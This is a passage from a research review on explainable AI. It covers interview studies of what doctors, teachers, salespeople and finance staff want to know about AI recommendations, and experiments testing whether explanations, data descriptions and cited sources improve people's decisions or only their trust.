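Participants also ranked the 4W by importance, with 1 as the highest rank. The average ranks were 1.90 for "what", 1.97 for "why", 3.03 for "who" and 3.10 for "when". The differences between "what" and "why" and between "who" and "when" each amount to about two rank positions in total across all 29 people, so it is safer to conclude only that the first two ranked above the last two. People used the outcome to decide whether to read on, and the reason to understand the decision behind it. The order stayed the same when they imagined a similar feature in their own field.

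The best evidence in the study comes from what participants said they already did at work, rather than from the mock-up. One security team kept a timeline of false alarms by hand, and another linked its incident reports to a chat channel. Colleagues messaged each other to ask what they had done about the AI's alerts. A senior salesperson called the confidence level in a real pricing tool "gibberish" and could use the tool only with background information from other sellers. These people clearly want this information, since they spend working time collecting it without any researcher having suggested it.

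### Surveillance and other risks

A senior security analyst thought the records would be extremely important for audits but also saw a "dark side". The analyst said staff would be out of luck in organisations that "love to surveil people". Other participants asked who would see the information about them and what those people could do with it. Most salespeople were happy with full visibility, but many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns.

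Some suggested showing only a colleague's position, or only totals for the whole team. That would protect people but remove one of the main uses of "who", which is finding someone to call.

Participants worried about groupthink too. A human resources manager thought it would do more damage in hiring than in sales. Participants also worried about volume, since three hundred comments are much harder to read than three. Comments might also reveal confidential information. Someone has to write them, which one participant called a hard sell to oncologists who are already short of time. The researchers add that if the company updates the model, the old records describe the behaviour of a different system.

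### Twelve kinds of information

The 4W cover one type of contextual information, but Mansi and colleagues looked at a wider range for their catalogue of user actions. They interviewed nine doctors about an imaginary tool that recommends drug doses and five computer science teachers about one that places students in courses. The screens were static pictures, so participants had to describe what they expected each button to do. The researchers coded 737 quotations and grouped the information people wanted into 12 categories under four themes.

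| Theme | Information category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model exposure | User variables | Which of the patient's data led to this drug |
| | Alternative outcomes with the model | What the tool would recommend if a test score changed |
| Model creation | Model specification | The type of algorithm and its accuracy |
| | AI creators' assumptions | How the designers expect doctors to work |
| | Data sourcing and use | Whether the data came from one hospital or the whole country |
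| User environment | Cross references | Medical guidelines or state teaching standards |
| | Qualifications | Whether a trainee or a pain specialist rejected the drug |
| | Other users' experiences | What other teachers considered in a similar case |
| | Relationships with other users | Who else is making decisions about this patient |
| User accountability | Pathways for system support | How quickly someone will correct an error |
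| | Consequences for the user | What could happen to the doctor who uses the tool |
| | Consequences with other stakeholders | Whether the patient can afford the drug |

Only three of the 12 categories (user variables, alternative outcomes and model specification) concern the model's computation. The other nine cover contextual information. This split partly reflects how the researchers drew the categories, so it doesn't measure importance. But participants most often mentioned cross references, a contextual category covering sources they already trusted and could compare with the AI's output.

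Some requests were very specific. One teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system, because they needed the recommendation now. A doctor wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes. Another teacher, told that the model was 95% accurate, asked what happens to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

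The catalogue also lists 60 actions that people said they would take with this information, in the same three groups as Mansi and Riedl's earlier review: 13 interactions with the tool, 17 steps outside it and 30 changes of mind, or "mental state actions". Changes of mind account for 2,190 mentions, more than four-fifths of the total, compared with 200 for interactions with the tool and 270 for outside steps.

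This makes the catalogue less demanding than it seems. One doctor said information about the model's variables would make them trust it more, then remarked that this was "not an active verb". If trusting a tool more counts as an action, a persuasive but false explanation can count as actionable, because listing an action does not show whether it was informed.

### Using the catalogue in child welfare

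Mansi and colleagues illustrate the catalogue with a tool that helps child-welfare workers identify children at risk of violence. The example draws on earlier research about a real system. It goes roughly like this:

1. The designers write down what they expect to happen. They show a cumulative risk score and expect workers to change their decisions about which cases to investigate.
2. They ask workers what they would actually do with the score. Suppose that few mention changing a decision. Most say they would consult someone or share their reasoning, because investigating a case involves several people.
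3. The designers look up which information doctors and teachers linked to similar actions. This might lead them to add co-workers' past decisions and experience, or the child's earlier health problems and what happened to children with similar ones.
4. They repeat the evaluation with the new version and see whether workers use the added information.

The procedure would catch the common mistake of building an explanation for a decision that no single person makes. Mansi and colleagues also warn that when a worker complains that "the system" doesn't fit their process, they may mean the whole screen, including the contact button, while the developers think the complaint is about the algorithm.

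But the example is hypothetical, and the catalogue comes from two other professions. The catalogue also measures only whether people act as the designers intended. If a worker consults a colleague and they agree to ignore a child in danger, the tool still counts as having supported the action "consult another person".

### Participants who did not want more context

Some interviewees did not value every category. One doctor wanted to know whether the designers' assumptions matched good clinical practice, but added that a wrong assumption would not matter if the system "still provides the right answer" and followed the same line of thinking. A teacher did not care about the assumptions as long as the output was favourable.

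The doctor's position is reasonable but hard to apply. When prescribing, the doctor can tell whether the tool's answer is right mainly by whether it matches their own judgement, and they need the tool least when it does. The designers' assumptions matter more when the tool and the doctor disagree.

Another doctor objected to other users' reports of consequences because they could spread anecdotes at the expense of evidence. This is a serious problem for social transparency in medicine, where professional standards rank a controlled trial well above a colleague's experience. Doctors might give three comments about a drug more weight than a trial with thousands of patients simply because the comments are on the screen. The objection is weaker in sales, where there is no trial to consult and a colleague's last deal may be the best evidence available.

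### Doctors and legal liability

The catalogue has a category for consequences to the user, and a later study suggests that these can determine whether doctors use a tool at all. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 19 American physicians about a drug recommendation tool. Nine of them appear to be the doctors from the first study, so the two studies are not independent.

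The physicians compared the tool with the safety warnings in their electronic health records. To prescribe certain drugs, they must click to confirm that they have reviewed the risks, and the click goes into the medical record. They did not know whether opening an AI explanation would leave a similar trace, or how a court would treat that trace. One physician wanted to tick a feedback box to improve the recommendations but worried about what the tick would mean if the patient was harmed and sued. Another asked whether noticing an error created a duty to report it, and would email the medical director instead of using the built-in feedback feature.

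A feedback button gave these doctors a reason to stay away, even though it looks like a clear example of actionability because it invites the user to do something.

They wanted four kinds of information:

- medical guidelines and published research to set beside the recommendation
- their own hospital's guidelines, which sometimes differ from national ones
- material to help them explain a treatment to patients
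- contact details and qualifications of people who could check the output or fix the tool

This helps because a doctor who follows accepted standards and documents it is easier to defend, though none of it is legal advice. All but one of the physicians said they would form their own view and check it against the guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. For someone working in that order, the most useful thing on the screen may be a note that the AI's recommendation departs from the guideline, whatever the reason.

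The study also complicates the security analyst's remark about distributing risk. Almost all the physicians wanted to keep consulting colleagues and documenting the advice. But one had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted another provider, did not follow the guidelines, and was liable when the patient was harmed. In medicine, a colleague's agreement apparently offers little protection when a decision departs from accepted standards.

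These are doctors' beliefs about the law, not a legal analysis. Information that protects a doctor in court doesn't necessarily lead to a better dose. But a doctor who won't open an explanation for fear of a lawsuit can't benefit from it, however good it is.

### Finance and other occupations

*Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about AI tools already in use in the financial sector, conducted at two companies as part of a Dutch research project. One company lends to businesses and has a tool that estimates the chance of approving a credit request and shows the three most important factors. The other supplies a tool that scores insurance claims for risk of fraud and shows the top five factors. The researchers interviewed five people at each company without giving them a list of possible needs.

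People at both companies wanted explanations that pointed to a next step. An engineer at the fraud company said that claim investigators understood why the model had flagged a claim, but then asked what they were supposed to do with that information. Interviewees there also wanted a coherent story, because five separate factors do not give a plausible account of how someone committed fraud. Nobody at the lender mentioned this, probably because assessing a loan is more like checking conditions one by one.

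The third theme was additional context. Interviewees at both companies described the AI's output as a starting point that staff supplement with other knowledge. This partly supports the gap argument, because it confirms that the decision depends on information from outside the model. But they said the human expert supplies that information, so it doesn't follow that the tool should display it.

Kim and colleagues compared these themes with 73 earlier user studies of XAI and found that only one had evaluated whether explanations were actionable. But they deliberately looked for needs that the literature had neglected, so their three themes are not a ranking of what matters most. The interviewees from the fraud company were developers and consultants rather than the claim handlers who use the tool.

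Studies from 2026 suggest that people's needs vary with their experience and job. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers who made the final decision wanted to know when the AI's output might be unreliable, which features had shaped it and what alternatives it had evaluated. Detailed explanations could annoy experts, while compressed ones might give trainees too little guidance. A fixed list of needs is therefore hard to apply, because a new seller and a veteran using the same pricing tool may want different explanations.

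In *SpheriCity* (2026), sustainability experts who tried a chatbot judged its credibility by whether they could see citations and trace the evidence. They also preferred structured summaries to a single definitive answer because their decisions usually involve trade-offs. A seller who asks for the source of a budget figure similarly wants to know the data's provenance, although the experts wanted sources for claims in a text rather than for a model's inputs.

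People do not always notice that an explanation fails to answer their question. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants three kinds of explanation and asked them four questions a user might have. No single explanation could correctly answer all four. The study examined how people reason when they look for information beyond an explanation's scope, and how to correct the resulting misunderstandings. Missing information may therefore do harm even when nobody asks for it, because users can read an answer into the explanation they have.

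### How the mock-up shapes the answer

The studies tend to find demand for whatever they showed participants. Ehsan et al. showed participants their colleagues' decisions, and participants valued seeing them. The mock-ups for doctors and teachers had a search bar that led to research papers, teaching standards and local information. Many participants relied on it heavily, and cross references became the most frequently mentioned category. For the liability study, the researchers built the catalogue's categories into the mock-up from the start, and after the first round they added things that the first nine physicians had asked for. The next ten physicians wanted similar information, but this is weaker confirmation than if they had been shown a blank screen.

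Interviews can also understate how useful an explanation would be, because people rarely ask for things they have never seen. The IBM designers recalled only three user questions about counterfactuals, but several designers saw uses for them once introduced to the idea. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, so users may just have been unfamiliar with them.

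Suggestion cannot explain all of the findings, because the finance interviews used no mock-up and the security teams had built their records of past decisions before researchers contacted them. Future studies could gather more evidence of this kind by recording what people ask for before they see a design, or by making them spend time to get each piece of information. A seller who would give up two minutes of a client call to read a colleague's note probably wants it more than one who only says in an interview that it would be useful.

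People may not benefit from explanations even when they strongly want them and ask for them unprompted. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared what people said about explanations with what they did. Participants generally welcomed explanations of the AI's scheduling advice, and four linked explanations to greater trust and willingness to act on the advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

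Eye-tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers conclude that the explanation replaced some of the checking and served mainly as reassurance. This is plausible, but we cannot tell what people are thinking from where they look. Acceptance and confidence also do not measure whether the schedules got better or worse.

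## Experiments on explanations of the model alone

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires a task with a known right answer and a comparison group that gets the AI's advice without the explanation.

### What the standard design compares

A typical experiment gives three groups of people the same task. One group works alone, one sees the AI's recommendation, and one sees the recommendation with an explanation of how the model reached it. In a hypothetical result, the groups get 60%, 72% and 73% of cases right, respectively.

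| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI against alone | The advice | +12 points |
| AI and explanation against alone | Advice and explanation together | +13 points |
| AI and explanation against AI | The explanation | +1 point |

A researcher who left out the middle condition would see a 13-point gain and might credit all of it to the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) calls this "a reasonable but flawed inference". In its experiment, AI predictions alone generally improved accuracy, and the evidence that adding explanations helped further was inconclusive.

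It also helps to know how accurate the AI is by itself. If it gets 75% of cases right, all three groups would do better by accepting all its recommendations.

In some experiments each person goes through all the conditions, which controls for differences between people but means that the order of the conditions can affect the results. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six aids, such as a text explanation or a confidence score. Because the aid always came last, any improvement might be due to seeing the question a third time.

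The second step still shows what people do with unexplained advice. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right by themselves (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers (42%). They were about as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, which is the problem that explanations are supposed to solve. It is unclear whether visual explanations solved it, because the paper reports both that they significantly improved accuracy and that they did not.

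### How many explanations people have tested

Most XAI methods are probably never tested in an experiment like this. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, then read the papers that seemed to involve people.

| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 |
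| Title or abstract also mentions testing with people | 253 |
| On topic | 237 |
| Contains some form of human study | 128 |

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, the figure behind the title.

That figure is almost certainly too low. To be counted in the second row, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", two common ways to describe this kind of research. The abstract of a 2025 experiment on retirement decisions with 189 participants contains none of the required phrases. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to see how many the search had missed. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated its method with users. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise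 the share to only 7%.

Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether the method seemed explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously poor explanation. Such a paper counts as validated with humans but provides no evidence about decisions.

### Early results and the cost of checking

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with help from a model, and only some of them could see how it worked. Those who could see the workings of a simple model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes.

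Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including questions from the American law school admission test. People who worked with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no observable improvement. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which reanalyses the data, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI.

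In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. In one design, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. As Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

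Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce overreliance on a simulated AI when participants were solving hard mazes. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain by checking.

Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five, each wrong answer costs $10, and checking catches every mistake. Checking then saves an average of $2 per maze, so it is worth up to $2 of effort.

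- In an easy maze, finding the path takes $1 of effort. People check with or without an explanation.
- In a hard maze without an explanation, finding the path takes $5 of effort. People accept the AI's answer.
- In a hard maze with a clear explanation, following the marked path takes $1 of effort. People check, and overreliance falls.
- In a hard maze with a complicated explanation, working through it takes $4 of effort. People accept the AI's answer, as they would have done without it.

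On this account, people who ignore explanations are not necessarily lazy or irrational, because reading many explanations takes more effort than it saves. The account also suggests that explanations should work best where they make a hard answer easy to verify. For example, a person can see whether a marked path is open or blocked. The seller with the $100 recommendation cannot check it this way, because studying "+$15 for past budget" will not show whether the client will pay.

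*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which domain experts received either a prediction alone or a prediction with a heat map. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heat maps was a fifth of the rate without them. A heat map marks a place on an image that an expert can inspect. This may have made the predictions easy to check, although the comparison does not show that this was why the error rate was lower.

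Explanations that are quick to read do not always help, however. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) had 500 people search social media posts for signs of an epidemic. Some of those given AI suggestions also saw the keyword behind each suggestion, its confidence score, or both. This extra information did not significantly affect how much people used the suggestions or trusted the AI. People were more inclined to accept suggestions when the search was harder, with about 9% of the posts relevant instead of 36%, even though those suggestions were less accurate.

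### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment with professional fraud analysts. Their group worked with Feedzai, a company that uses machine learning to detect fraud, and had its analysts review past online purchases. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent.

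The analysts always saw the transaction details and the model's score. In some conditions they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction) or TreeInterpreter (which traces a prediction through a model made of decision trees). None of the three improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

This result deserves more weight than a similar one from an online panel because the users, data and decision were realistic. It also fits the complaint from the finance interviews that explanations did not tell fraud investigators what to do next. But those investigators worked on insurance claims at a different company, and the Feedzai experiment did not test what else its analysts might have needed.

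### Loan applications and student dropouts

Two experiments from 2025 examined how people use explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications. Most had little experience with loans. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it, earning a bonus for each correct decision.

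The experiment had six conditions, with about 48 people in each. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar past applications, a SHAP feature attribution, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals. The AI was right on 83% of its test data, but the researchers picked the eight applications so that it was right on only five, to have more chances to observe overreliance.

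Cau and Spano did not find support for their prediction that feature attributions would produce the most accurate decisions. The estimated effect of feature attributions was 0.34 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct decision by about 1.4 and would take someone from 60% correct to 68%. The p-value was 0.035, above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals had a slightly larger estimated effect (0.39, p = 0.015) but missed the same threshold. The study used the group without AI as its baseline, so these figures seem to combine the effect of the explanation with that of the AI's advice.

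A later exploratory analysis was more favorable to counterfactuals. They increased accuracy by 0.87 in log-odds when the AI was wrong, but this gain shrank by 0.84 when the AI was right. This suggests that counterfactuals helped people catch the AI's mistakes and made almost no difference otherwise, which is what a good explanation should do. The finding needs to be tested in a new experiment, because the researchers had not predicted it and it rests on only three applications that the AI got wrong. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

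The confidence score had a much clearer effect. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4. But the score was a poor guide to when to agree in these eight applications, because the AI was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones.

Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Their analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the same kind of feature attribution, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

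Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's answer. Accepting every recommendation would have given 73.3%. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

Text explanations were very persuasive. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, though the confidence interval runs from 2 to almost 22. They were less good at showing people when to switch:

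| Switched to the AI's answer after a text explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Participants with AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People new to AI found the text almost equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. The second group was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it also rejected about half of the good advice.

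Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who received this test, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and it appeared with the easiest student, for whom the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them, perhaps because they saw no reason to study an argument for something they already believed.

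### Empty explanations

If people are persuaded by explanations they hardly read, explanations with no content, which psychologists call placebic, might persuade them equally well. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used placebic explanations to separate how much people like an explanation from how much it helps them.

The researchers asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetime. Claiming later increases each monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. The researchers divided the participants equally into three groups, and everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each one. One group received no explanation. Another received an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person in the long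 run. The third received an informative one, such as that this person has a long lifespan and so should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without any help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.52 |

People who had received informative explanations were about six months closer to the best age than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.0025). They were about four months closer than those who had received no explanation. That difference was not significant (p = 0.073), although the informative group did earn significantly higher bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036).

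Participants in both explanation groups were equally satisfied with the AI, and their satisfaction had almost no relation to their errors (r = −0.07). A company that surveyed its sales staff about their satisfaction with a new explanation feature could therefore get equally positive answers whether or not the feature contained anything useful. Participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand did correlate with performance (r = −0.32), so some subjective ratings are informative.

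The experiment measures learning rather than the use of advice. The AI was never wrong, and participants took the test without it. The researchers wrote the informative explanations themselves, and these taught a general rule about pensions more than they described a model's computation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should test such learning explicitly. Most of the experiments above provide little evidence about learning, because they measure decisions within a single short session.

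Explanations that contain no information about the model can also seem to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. A heat map of the words that influenced the AI improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13). A heat map that highlighted words at random improved it by 7 points (3 to 10), and the two intervals overlap.

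Random highlighting cannot show people when the AI is right. But the AI was much better than people at this task, so anything that makes them more willing to follow it will raise their scores. Lai and Tan found that people accepted more of the AI's recommendations when they saw more information from it. Much of the real heat map's benefit could therefore come from persuasion, which would do harm if the AI were worse than its users. The pension experiment took the AI away before the test, so persuasion could not raise scores, and the empty explanations had no benefit.

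### Pooled results

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the first meta-analysis on XAI, averaged the results of experiments from only nine papers. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), it found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without help, but not significantly better than people given the advice alone. Explanations seemed to work better for text than for tabular data.

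*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analyses 27 papers. In its comparison of advice with and without explanations, which covers 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly on average. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. The analysis covers only classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, so it does not apply directly to setting a price.

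Other meta-analyses examine more broadly whether people and AI do better together. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers mostly older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results.

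| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The negative numbers mean that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. This comparison is less certain for 2026 because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

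Results varied greatly between experiments. In the 2026 data, I², the share of variation that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second. The result of using a tool for a particular job may therefore differ considerably from the average.

The two analyses seem to give conflicting results on explanations. Guo and colleagues note that the 2024 study found no significant improvement in decisions from providing them, whereas the 2026 study found a greater advantage over people working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). But the 2026 result comes from comparing different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. A chatbot's "explanation" may also include facts about the problem, not just an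 account of how the model reached its answer. Haag's narrower comparison addresses the question more directly because it compares advice with and without explanations.

### When an explanation can change a decision

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides two benchmarks that help locate what goes wrong when people rely on AI advice. The upper benchmark is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. The lower benchmark is the performance of the better of two crude policies, always following the AI or always following the person.

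Suppose the floor is 70% correct, the ceiling is 80%, real participants score 73%, and an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as they did would score 79%. The participants fall 7 points short of the ceiling. One point is the framework's reliance loss (80 − 79), which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other six are discrimination loss (79 − 73), which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. As shares of the 10 points between floor and ceiling, these losses are 10% and 60%.

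Applying the framework to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment confirms that people followed the AI too often. But correcting this would have helped them very little, because nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. A general warning to be more sceptical would not have fixed the discrimination loss, because people needed to know which recommendations to doubt.

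An explanation can help a user decide when to follow the AI only if it differs between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, by enough to change what the user should do. For example, a tool might be right in 70 of 100 cases, while a user deciding alone would be right in 60. In 50 of those cases, the explanation might give the client's past budget as the main factor.

| Tool right when budget is the main factor | Tool right otherwise | Best policy | Correct decisions |
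|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | Always follow the tool | 70 |
| 32 of 50 | 38 of 50 | Always follow the tool | 70 |
| 21 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Decide alone when budget is the main factor | 79 |

In the top row, the explanation is useless for this decision, however faithful it is to the model. In the middle row, it contains information about the tool's errors, but the tool still outperforms the user in both halves. Reading the explanation helps only in the bottom row, and even then the user has to know that budget-driven recommendations are unreliable, which the explanation does not include.

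Guo and colleagues prove the stronger result that an ideal user who can already see a model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation of the model. The explanation is a function of those inputs and that output, so it cannot add any information to them. This ideal user also knows exactly how the inputs, output and explanation relate to the right answer, which no seller or doctor does. An explanation can still help real people by drawing their attention to something in the data that they would have overlooked, or when the screen hides some of the inputs.

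Researchers can therefore estimate how much an explanation could help before they build anything. They have people do the task without explanations, then calculate how much an ideal user could gain by adding the explanation to those people's decisions. The possible gain was moderate for the hotel reviews. It was close to zero for almost every type of explanation in Bansal and colleagues' other task, in which people judged whether a product review was positive. The actual effects in that task ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of two.

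The proof does not cover contextual information, because it isn't computed from the model's inputs and output. A note that the client froze its spending last week, for example, could improve even an ideal user's decision. Context therefore has an advantage in principle, but a seller who spends less than five seconds on a feature attribution may not spend any longer on the note.

### Other causes of a weak effect

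Weak results show that model explanations were not sufficient in the tasks researchers tested. We cannot conclude from them that people decided badly because they lacked context, since participants may not have read the explanation, or it may have been unrelated to the AI's errors.

In many of these experiments, there was also almost no information about the case beyond what participants saw. The loan applicants were rows in a public dataset with eleven usable columns, and participants saw all eleven. They had no colleague who had met the applicant and no email containing a relevant fact. Such a task can show that an attribution does not help, but it cannot test whether outside knowledge about the case would.

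Chen and Talwalkar describe a second experiment based on assigning conference papers to expert reviewers, a task in which a model can suggest candidates and an organiser then picks one. In the simplified version, ordinary participants matched a short summary to the right article from a list. Highlights from popular XAI methods made participants more confident, and most thought the highlights helped, but their decisions were significantly worse than with the model's score alone. In one example, the phrase that distinguished the right article from the others was about rising river levels, and SHAP did not visibly highlight it.

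The researchers then designed a task-specific method that highlighted similar passages in the two texts. People who used it did better than those given SHAP or only the score. The method compared the texts instead of explaining how the model produced its score, so it was not a model explanation. It also didn't provide contextual information, because participants could already see every highlighted phrase in the texts.

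## Experiments that add data sources, known limits or colleagues' decisions

Contextual information can improve a decision only if people notice it, believe it and know how to use it. Few experiments give this information to only some participants and then score everyone's decisions, and some measure trust instead.

### Descriptions of the training data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) described training data for people who use AI systems. They turned datasheets, which dataset creators write for developers, into plain questions and answers about where the data came from, whom it covered and what errors it contained.

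Twenty-seven people read descriptions of the data for four imaginary systems. The descriptions for a bail advice system and a facial expression recognition system contained obvious warning signs, such as a small sample or an uneven mix of races. The data for a university admissions system and a speech recognition system were fairly balanced. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the balanced data and 26.5 for the flawed data. Fairness ratings were also higher for the balanced data, and both differences were significant.

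This may be evidence that people can use such descriptions to tell good data from bad, but the warning signs always appeared with the same two systems, and people may distrust a bail algorithm regardless of its data. Anik and Bunt also had no group that saw the systems without a description, because they preferred to cover more scenarios.

The interviews afterwards are more convincing. Twenty-two participants said that the content of the descriptions affected their trust. One had assumed that a clever algorithm prepared the data, and lost confidence on learning that paid online workers did it. Another gave an example of how a general fact about the data could matter in a single case. An applicant from India would have reason to doubt a rejection by a system whose data included only 1% Indians. The other five participants said that the mere existence of a description made them trust the system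 more, so a company could win their trust even by publishing an honest description of poor data.

Nobody in the study had to accept or reject a recommendation, so it measures trust and perceived fairness but not reliance or decision quality.

### Sources that users can check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) scored the answers of 308 participants, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

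| Participants' correct answers | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Average of the two | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The average scores are close to chance because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources led to appropriate reliance, with participants agreeing more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong.

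For example, Theta wrongly answers yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A reader who looks up the figures will find that Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. The source helps the reader tell the right answer from the wrong one because it supports only the right one, whereas a fluent paragraph can accompany either.

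Most participants never opened a link, though (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Clicking may not explain this difference, since the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on each question.

Theta was wrong half the time, which exaggerates the harm that a persuasive explanation does, so the results don't show that a chatbot should offer sources and drop its explanations. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 72% of answers right with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. On the same assumption, showing both would beat showing sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time.

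The explanations in this experiment also differ from the ones XAI usually studies, because they gave facts in support of an answer and did not describe how the model had reached it. The sources provided evidence about the question, not about the model's training data.

Sources help only if they are good, and Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search results to 4,927 Americans and gave some of them references that were broken or invented. References increased trust in AI-generated results and willingness to share them, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. The experiment did not score people's decisions, but it suggests that many people treat a link as a sign of quality without following it.

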